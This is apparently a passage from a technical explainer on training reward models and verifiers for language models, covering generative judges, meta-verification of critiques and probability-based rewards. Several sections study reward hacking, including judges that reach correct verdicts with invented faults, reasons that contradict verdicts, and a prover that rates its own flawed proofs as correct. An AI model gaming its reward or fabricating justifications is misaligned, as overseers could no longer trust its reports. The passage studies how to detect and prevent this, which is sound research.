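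Developers often train a generative judge by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. In the RM-R1 experiments, reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out the model's full reasoning ability. For DeepSeek-GRM, either stage alone produced most of the gain from using both. The average score was 66.1 with neither stage, 68.8 with imitation alone, 68.7 with reinforcement learning alone, and 69.9 with both.

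The EnGRICH experiments allow a rough comparison of the three methods. Reinforcement learning on verdicts with GRPO did only slightly better than DPO, reaching 65.9% against 65.8% with Qwen3 and 67.4% against 66.9% with Gemma 3. Both beat imitation, but that comparison is less fair because the imitation judges were trained on only the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while GRPO could use 60,000 labelled pairs.

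### How DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles

RM-R1 picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek-GRM gives every answer its own score, so it can judge one answer or many. Before scoring, it writes a set of criteria, called principles, for the question at hand.

DeepSeek's researchers first tested whether principles help a judge. They had GPT-4o write principles and score answers with them, then kept the principles that led to the right verdict. On a set of hard chat questions, Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with the selected ones. The selected principles had an unfair advantage because the researchers used the right verdicts to choose them. Still, the test suggested that a judge could improve by learning to write better principles.

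Training works as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and all the answers, and writes principles for this case. For the warfarin question, it might write that a good reply warns about bleeding and suggests a safer painkiller.
2. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number score, normally from 1 to 10, and a program extracts the scores from the text.
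4. The program compares the scores with the label. The reward is 1 if the best answer has the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise. If there is only one answer, its score has to match the known one exactly.
5. GRPO compares four such judgements of the same answers, and makes the principles and critiques in the successful ones more likely.

Training doesn't reward the principles directly, so they become more common only if they help the judge reach the right verdict. Without this step, the average score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. The training also needed a strong KL penalty, because with a weak one the judge tended to collapse on certain types of question, such as ordinary chat.

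The imitation stage used 186,000 critiques and over a million general instructions, and the reinforcement learning stage that followed used 237,000 examples. Without the general instructions, the imitation-trained judge scored 63.3 instead of 68.8.

Since the judge writes new principles each time, a developer can run it repeatedly on the same answers and add up the scores. With eight judgements, the scale of 1 to 10 becomes 8 to 80, which makes ties less likely. The average benchmark score rose from 67.9 with one judgement to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. It reached 72.8 when a second model, which the developers call a meta reward model, rated the 32 judgements and they counted only the half it rated highest. The meta reward model learned to predict whether a judgement had reached the right verdict, so it had no direct training in whether the reasons were true.

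DeepSeek-GRM remained weak on questions with checkable answers. On one set of such questions it scored 59.8, or 63.2 with all the extra voting, while a scalar model trained on compatible data scored 66.7.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a judge writes eight critiques and six of them pick the right answer. Two of those six rely on faults that don't exist. GRPO gives these two the same advantage as the four sound critiques, +0.58, so the judge becomes more likely to invent faults.

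In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for adverts of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the second of two responses, as did a human expert. The expert rejected the first partly because it left out the product's name and broke the character limit. The larger model also found both faults, but o3-mini praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

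Judges often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same answers. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. The true rates may be lower, because a critique can differ from the human one and still be valid. In solutions to maths problems, the researchers rarely found a right answer with invalid reasoning. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a maths problem has so many possible answers that it is hard to get right by luck.

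The same problem appears when models judge whether a proof is valid, which is also a choice between two options. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 expert-checked proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an explanation that sufficiently matched the experts' for only 55.1% of them. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had inadequate reasons.

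This matters even though only the verdict becomes a reward. A judge that relies on emoji or confident headings will be right only while those features correlate with quality, and a policy in training can easily learn to add them. Developers also read critiques to find out why an answer scored badly, which is pointless if the critique is a justification made up after the fact.

Two of these papers independently found that rewarding verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. The table shows the results, as percentages, for judges before reinforcement learning, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on both verdicts and reasons.

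| Paper and measure | Before | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy*: human reasons found, general tasks | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| *Outcome Accuracy*: human reasons found, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit*: right on single criteria | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit*: right final verdict | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 |

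With verdict-only training, the judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit* became better at picking the winner but worse at explaining its choice. In *Outcome Accuracy*, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge seemed to choose a winner first and then find reasons to praise it.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

Mathematical proofs are a good place to tackle this problem because an expert can usually tell whether a reported fault is real. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier for proofs and then used it as the reward model for a proof-writing policy.

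A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for 17,503 problems from online archives of maths contests, and mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier had to read a problem and a proof, describe any faults, and score the proof on the same scale.

At first the reward had two parts. The format reward, $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The score reward measures how close the verifier's score $s'$ is to the expert's score $s$:

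$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gives 1, the score reward is 0.5. The verifier's total reward is the product of the two parts.

Under this reward, the verifier could correctly give a proof 0, blame a step that was correct, and still earn the full reward. So the researchers added meta-verification, which checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real and justify its score.

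The experts now scored the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores through reinforcement learning with the same kind of format and score rewards. Its own score for an analysis then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The three parts are multiplied, so the reward is 0 if any of them is 0. An analysis with the right score but an invented fault now gets a reward of 0 if the meta-verifier detects that the fault is invented.

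The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate, so the extra reward seems to have improved only the reasons. But the meta-verifier that supplied the training reward also measured the improvement, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this particular model scores highly.

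### Training a prover with the verifier

With the verifier in place, the researchers trained the proof-writing policy, or prover. They found that a prover asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found faults. They therefore had the prover write a proof and then its own analysis, and rewarded both:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}\right)$$

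The proof reward is the verifier's score for the proof. The second term rewards the prover for giving its own proof the same score as the verifier does, with valid reasons. If the format is right and the meta-verifier accepts the analysis, the rewards look like this:

| Proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

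A prover that can't solve a problem earns a higher reward for reporting the failure than for presenting a faulty proof as correct. It earns a higher reward still if it finds and fixes the faults before submitting the proof.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. Human labelling was slow, so the researchers automated it:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
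2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The paper reports good agreement with experts in quality checks, but gives no figure in its main text.

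For the hardest contest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, plus part of a fifth. Both scores reached gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

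These results are strong evidence that the verifier is useful, since the prover learned from its scores and the search relied on the same skill. They don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the paper reports no contest results for a prover trained without it.

### Checking reasons outside mathematics

A judge's reasons on general questions are often matters of opinion, such as whether a poem is dull, rather than fact, such as whether a proof divides by zero. Developers who want to check these reasons therefore usually compare them with the reasons that people give.

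*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this with HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people explain their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and another model matched these with the judge's points. Each of the judge's points can match only one human point, so a vague remark can't earn credit more than once. The best of the 19 models tested found only about 40% of the human points.

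For training, the paper multiplies the reward for the right verdict by a reward for the reasons, which is larger when the points that match a person's reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose a person gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third points match two of them. The first match scores 1, because every point so far has matched, and the second scores 2/3, because two of the first three points have matched. The reward for the reasons is the sum of these scores divided by the person's four reasons, (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the judge's first two points had matched instead, the reward would have been 0.5.

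A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 84.6 on two benchmarks, against 80.3 with verdicts alone. But its reasons improved much more on general tasks, which it had trained on, than on creative writing. In creative writing, the share of human reasons it found rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

This method needs a human explanation for every training example, and most preference data have only labels. EnGRICH addresses this by training a model on 12,000 examples with human critiques to write the key points that a good critique should cover. It can then write key points for the other 48,000 examples. A second model checks the judge's critique and labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's quality is

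$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, $q$ is 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge had left out the point it got wrong, $q$ would be 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers $q$ more than an omission does. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of $q$ for a right one.

EnGRICH also uses cases where every verdict in a group is wrong, from which the judge would normally learn nothing. It shows the judge which key points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, but not the right verdict, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the old one.

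Training with a reward for critique quality raised average accuracy to 69.2% with Qwen3 and 70.3% with Gemma 3, about three percentage points more than GRPO on verdicts alone. It also reduced the share of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques, from 25.8% to 17.1%. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques by comparing them with human ones, so this result doesn't depend on grading by the models that supplied the reward.

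*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* instead checks the judge's verdict on each criterion separately. The judge writes a rubric, picks the better answer on each criterion, and then picks an overall winner. A small separate model, which stays fixed during training, is given the question, the two answers and a single criterion, and it picks the better answer on that criterion or marks a tie. The judge earns credit each time its verdict matches the small model's. The small model isn't given the overall winner, so it can't adjust its verdicts to fit. If the judge marks its overall winner as better on every criterion, it therefore loses credit wherever the small model disagrees.

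The judge also learns from reference rubrics written by a much larger model. Removing these rubrics lowered the match between its criteria and people's from 35.3 to 28.8 on the paper's measure. Removing the small model lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 65.8% to 56.5%. A judge can therefore choose the wrong criteria or misjudge the right ones, and fixing one fault doesn't fix the other.

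### Combining the two rewards

Most of these methods reward a judge's reasons only if its verdict is right. *Outcome Accuracy* also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. EnGRICH does not reward reasons when the verdict is wrong, to avoid similar reward hacking.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting a verifier's reasons only when its verdict is right slows down learning, because a weak verifier then gets little feedback on its reasons early in training. The paper's verifier decides whether an image matches a description and, if not, points out the mismatch. The paper reports better results from treating the verdict and the explanation as two separate tasks, each with its own reward. The problem seems less serious for yes-or-no verdicts than the paper suggests, since guessing gets about half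 of them right on balanced data.

*Making Evaluation Explicit* adds a reward for sound decisions on individual criteria to a reward for picking the right winner. The judge can therefore earn some reward even if it picks the wrong winner, but it earns more if it gets both right.

### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

A verifier that misses a flaw once may find it on another attempt. In pessimistic verification, the verifier checks a proof several times, and the developer accepts the proof only if it passes every check. The verifier in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* checks each proof eight times. Kong and colleagues built this verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model in several stages, and evaluated each stage on 94 held-out examples.

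| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert-checked proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With all eight checks required | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

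The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a verifier can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything. Rewarding the reasons raised this score by only 2.6 points, which may be chance with so few examples. The largest gain, 12.7 points, came from better-balanced training data. Most of the proofs the experts had checked were flawed, and the verifier had learned to reject too many. The researchers had language models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then checked the results and added about 1,200 that passed to the training data as examples of valid proofs.

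The verifier's eight checks of a proof mostly give the same verdict, even when it is wrong. A single check accepted 23% of flawed proofs. If the checks erred independently, all eight would accept fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000, but they accepted 15%. Likewise, a single check accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, so only 19% would pass eight independent checks, but 79.4% did. Repeating a check therefore catches occasional errors but does little about flaws that the verifier consistently misses.

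### Who checks the meta-verifier?

A meta-verifier is also a language model and can be wrong. Another model added to check it would need checking too.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* replies that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. A verifier has to follow every step of a three-page proof to find a fault, but a meta-verifier checking the claim that the proof divides by zero in line 12 mainly has to look at that line. Shao and colleagues add that models need fewer examples to learn to check reported faults. If each level of checking is easier than the one below it, a developer can stop after one or two levels, when the task is simple enough for a model to do reliably or for a person to check quickly.

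The evidence for this reply is mixed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested whether three models could tell if critiques of general answers were sound. When the models judged the critiques unaided, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When they instead compared the main points with those in a human critique, the figures rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The test had only 49 examples, but the differences are large. The meta-verifier in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, which also had an expert's analysis to compare with, agreed with experts 96.7% of the time.

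Checking a judge's reasons is easy for a model that has a trusted human analysis to compare them with, and can be hard for one that doesn't. DeepSeek's meta-verifier worked without such an analysis, but it had trained on expert scores, and a fault in a proof is usually in a particular place. A critique of an essay can fail by dwelling on small points and missing the main problem, and a meta-verifier has to judge the essay as well as the critique to notice that.

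In some cases a simple rule can replace the meta-verifier. The verifier in *OmniVerifier-M1* draws a box around the part of the image that is wrong, and a program measures how much it overlaps with the correct box. In tests with two models, this worked about as well as having a language model compare written explanations, and computing the reward took 0.02 milliseconds per example instead of 20. The rule needs a correct box for every faulty training image, which people or another trusted source still have to supply.

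The argument that checking is easier also applies only to faults the verifier reports. If the verifier calls a flawed proof correct, there is no reported fault to check, and the meta-verifier would have to search the whole proof itself. DeepSeek's automatic labelling relies on repeated analyses to catch such cases, but if every analysis misses the flaw, the proof gets a label of 1 and the next verifier is trained to call it correct.

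## Can the model's own probabilities serve as the reward?

A generative model assigns a probability to anything it could produce, so a developer can use the probability of the behaviour itself, or of a known correct answer, as the reward. This differs from the "Yes" probability described earlier, which predicts a verdict. These rewards involve no critique, so developers don't have to check for invented faults, and some need no human labels. However, a probability measures how expected something is, and expected behaviour isn't always good.

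### Rewarding likely video frames

An early example comes from robotics and video games. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward called VIPER from videos of experts. They trained a video model to predict each frame from the frames before it, then stopped training it. While a policy practised the task, its reward at each step was the log-probability of the frame that came next:

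$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The reward is 0 for a frame that was certain to appear and more negative for less likely frames. The probability of a whole video is the product of these frame probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} r_t = \ln p(x_2, \dots, x_T \mid x_1)$$

Without discounting, the return is therefore the log-likelihood of the whole video, given its first frame. If three frames have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the rewards are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11. They add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36, which is the probability of all three together. VIPER only approximates this log-likelihood, because its model uses a limited number of previous frames and predicts compressed codes instead of pixels.

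Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks without using the tasks' own rewards. On 15 simulated control tasks, policies trained with VIPER performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward with full information about the simulation. VIPER also came close on seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, it did better than training on the true reward, which arrived only after a long series of correct actions, while VIPER gave feedback at every step.

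The expert videos came from policies already trained on the true rewards, or from a motion planner with full information. A policy or planner therefore had to solve nearly every task before VIPER could provide a reward for that task. In one test, though, a robot arm learned a task that the training videos never showed that arm performing.

### Why the most likely behaviour can be wrong

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of using the model's probabilities as the reward with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most likely sequence is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of −511, while an ordinary sequence with 600 heads has a log-probability of −673. A policy that could choose the flips would get the highest reward by choosing heads every time, although real data would almost never contain that sequence.

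For a robot, standing still is often the equivalent of 1,000 heads. Neighbouring frames in the robot-arm videos barely differed, and at the full frame rate the model gave motionless videos a high likelihood. Policies trained on this reward rarely moved the arm. Using only every fourth frame fixed the problem.

The more general remedy is to make the policy's videos match the experts' videos as a whole, including their variety. If $q$ is the distribution of the policy's videos and $p$ is the model's, the gap between them is the KL divergence:

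$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] - H(q)$$

The first term shrinks as the policy's videos become more likely. The second term contains the entropy $H(q)$, which measures how varied the videos are, so more variety also narrows the gap. For the coin, always choosing heads gives a gap of 511 − 0 = 511 and flipping normally gives 673 − 673 = 0, so the entropy term reverses the ranking that the first term alone would give.

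The entropy of a policy's videos is hard to compute, so VIPER uses an exploration bonus instead. One version rewards the policy for reaching situations where several predictive models disagree. Without any bonus, the policy's behaviour collapsed. But a novelty bonus is only a rough substitute for entropy, and according to the paper, the policy may still favour whatever the video model predicts most confidently in unpredictable environments.

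### Rewarding familiar situations

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found another problem with VIPER. Its rewards fell sharply on expert videos that the model hadn't seen in training, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. Their alternative ignores which frame actually came next. It uses a video diffusion model, which generates frames by gradually removing noise, and measures how varied the model's predictions are after the last two frames $c$:

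$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\ln p(x' \mid c)\right] = -H\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The idea is that a model trained on expert videos makes consistent predictions in situations that experts reach, and scattered ones elsewhere. If the model gives two possible next frames probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy reward is −0.33 whichever frame follows, while VIPER's reward is −0.11 for the first and −2.30 for the second. In an unfamiliar situation with four equally likely next frames, the entropy reward drops to −1.39. The diffusion model can't compute the entropy exactly, so the method estimates it from generated samples.

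With this reward, policies did 38% better than the best alternative on seven gripper tasks, and 35% better on three tasks with a robot hand. Every method in the comparison, including VIPER, also received the task's own reward for success, so these results don't show that entropy alone can teach a task. The full reward was

$$0.05\, r_{\text{entropy}} + 0.95\, r_{\text{novelty}} + r_{\text{success}}$$

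for all but one task, with the entropy term first rescaled. Much higher or lower weights on novelty gave worse results. Some of the benefit also came from randomness in the entropy estimate, since removing the sampling noise reduced performance. The entropy reward seems most useful for narrowing the search to places where experts go, while the other terms make the policy explore and finish the task.

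### The reward implied by preference training

Language models offer a similar choice of rewards. DPO, described earlier as a way to train judges on good and bad critiques, more often trains a policy directly on pairs of answers. It relies on a 2023 formula by Rafailov and colleagues that works backwards from a policy to a reward.

The derivation starts from the usual goal of earning reward without moving too far from a reference model:

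$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that achieves this maximum takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

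$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward. The remaining term, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, with true rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The implicit rewards are ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and ln(0.269/0.5) = −0.62. Both are 0.62 too low, but the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

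The derivation assumes that the policy has reached the exact optimum and that the reference model gives every possible answer nonzero probability. Learning the reward from comparisons also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can compute the log-ratio for any two language models, but the ratio recovers the intended reward only to the extent that these assumptions hold.

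### A reward in the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use no preference data. They argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call endogenous. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already connected next-token training with a method for inferring rewards from expert behaviour.

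A language model computes a number called a logit, $f(s,a)$, for each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$. It turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{f(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly differences between logits count. The logits play the same part as the soft Q-function in reinforcement learning, which estimates the future return from taking an action, including a bonus for keeping later choices varied. One form of inverse reinforcement learning fits the Q-function that makes the experts' actions most likely, just as next-token training fits the logits that make the tokens in the training text most likely. These are the same optimisation problem, so the logits are a valid Q-function.

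The value of a situation is $V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a e^{f(s,a)/\alpha}$. The reward for a token is its Q-value minus the value of the situation it leads to:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = f(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}) = \alpha \ln \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Over a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With the value after the last token set to zero, this leaves

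$$\sum_h r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The term $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO subtracts it. The endogenous reward therefore ranks finished answers by log-likelihood alone, as VIPER's return ranks videos.

Li and colleagues assume that the training text comes from an expert whose choices are nearly optimal for the true reward, and their guarantee also requires the model to match that expert closely. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability and $H$ is the length of the answer, the predicted preference between two answers is off by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. With $\alpha = 1$, an error of 0.01 and 500 tokens, that limit is 2.5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit gives no information in this case.

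The paper also proves that the error bound for a policy trained on this reward grows in proportion to $H$, while the bound for the original model grows with $H^2$. Both are upper limits, so they don't prove that the trained policy is better.

As in the coin problem, the policy that maximises this reward always gives the most likely answer. Adding an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ would turn the objective into $-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$ plus a constant, where $\hat\pi$ is the original model. The best policy would then be the original model, so training would change nothing. Training on the endogenous reward therefore works by concentrating probability on answers the model already favoured. Li and colleagues note that repeating the process with the improved model brings no further gain.

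On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the better answer the higher score 70.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the same model's "Yes" probability and 70.1% for the best scalar model in the comparison. But on the benchmark's hard pairs, the endogenous reward was right only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the "Yes" probability was right 57.8% of the time. The endogenous reward's overall score is also well below RM-R1's 83.9%.

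Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the paper's example, the original model drifts into nonsense and stray Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Training could produce that kind of improvement by concentrating probability on likely text, without adding any mathematical ability. The paper compares the trained model only with its starting point, so we can't tell whether the model also became better at maths.

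### Why implicit rewards fail on new wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested DPO's implicit reward more closely by comparing it with an explicit (ordinary scalar) reward model. They trained both from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models, which is that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Their test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single valid route.

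This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. With $\beta = 1$, making a correct answer 2.7 times as likely raises its reward by 1. If its probability started at one in a billion, the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit model's dependence on exact wording. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Training an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular tokens, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose the preferred reply to the warfarin question begins "Avoid ibuprofen". Training makes "Avoid" more likely as the first word, which leaves less probability for "Don't". A reply that begins "Don't take ibuprofen"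 can therefore lose reward, although it gives the same advice.

The mathematical analysis assumes that training leaves the internal representations unchanged, but the experiments allowed them to change. In one experiment, the models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original sentences perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had made the implicit model almost always prefer the wrong side when the wording changed.

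Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
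| Maths | Another maths benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The largest gap is on the second maths benchmark, where the task is the same but the solutions are worded differently. The implicit models did better when they moved from chat to maths and code, for reasons the paper leaves open. But they are weakest on new wordings of the same kind of task, which a policy in training constantly produces.

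The "Yes" probability doesn't share this weakness. Razin and colleagues found that it behaves like an explicit model, which suggests that the weakness comes from scoring the answer's own tokens rather than from using probabilities as such. Removing the reference model from the formula didn't close the gap.

### The probability of a reference answer

If a question has a known answer, a developer can use the probability of that answer as the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$, the program inserts the reference answer $y^*$ in place of the policy's own, and the reward is the probability the policy gives to it:

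$$r = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the correct answer is "6", and after some reasoning the policy would write "6" with probability 0.7. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.7 directly, so the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, if exactly one string counts as correct, the two methods have the same objective and VeriFree's updates are no noisier. The probability also has to come from the current policy, because another model's probability of "6" wouldn't predict how often this policy gets the answer right. Rewards based on a policy's confidence in its own answer, or on a majority vote among its answers, don't use an outside reference answer and have their own problems.

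Each update makes good reasoning more likely and also makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. VeriFree weights the second effect by the reward. Some earlier methods always gave it full weight, so they would train a policy to write "6" even after reasoning that ended in "a total of 7 apples".

VeriFree did about as well as training with a separate verifier model. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, it scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.9% for training with the verifier and 59.8% before training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, VeriFree scored 46.9% and training with the verifier scored 47.0%. The main advantage of VeriFree is therefore that the developer doesn't have to build or run a verifier. However, the training data contained only answers shorter than seven tokens.

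Long answers are harder because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends log-probabilities for long references, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds the reference's log-likelihood to an ordinary verifier's judgement. But taking the logarithm changes the objective. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, although it makes far less difference to how often the policy is right.

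*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If a three-token reference answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is about 0.006. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score the reference answer would get without reasoning, so the policy is rewarded only for what the reasoning adds. If the average is 0.9 with reasoning and 0.8 without, the reward is 0.1.

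In the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, RLPR averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based checker, 52.0 for a trained verifier and 49.4 for VeriFree. Replacing the average of the token probabilities with their product cut RLPR's score on one science benchmark from 55.4 to 33.5. Yu and colleagues ran the VeriFree comparison themselves, on a model that Zhou and colleagues hadn't trained, so the size of RLPR's lead over VeriFree is less certain than the benefit of averaging for long answers.

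Averaging can reward reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, and these benchmarks may not reveal this problem. Suppose the reference answer is "not safe", but the policy's reasoning has led it to expect "safe". It might give "not" a probability of 0.02 and then, after "not", give "safe" 0.98. The product is about 0.02, which is appropriately low, but the average is 0.50. Unlike VeriFree's reward, the average isn't the probability of being right, so the proof that VeriFree matches exact checking doesn't apply to it.

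### When a correct answer has different wording

Many questions have an answer that can be written in more than one way. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5", and the policy reasons correctly and then writes "1.6" with probability 0.90 and "8/5" with probability 0.05. It is right 95% of the time, but VeriFree's reward is 0.05. Worse reasoning that leads to "8/5" 20% of the time and to wrong answers otherwise would get a reward of 0.20.

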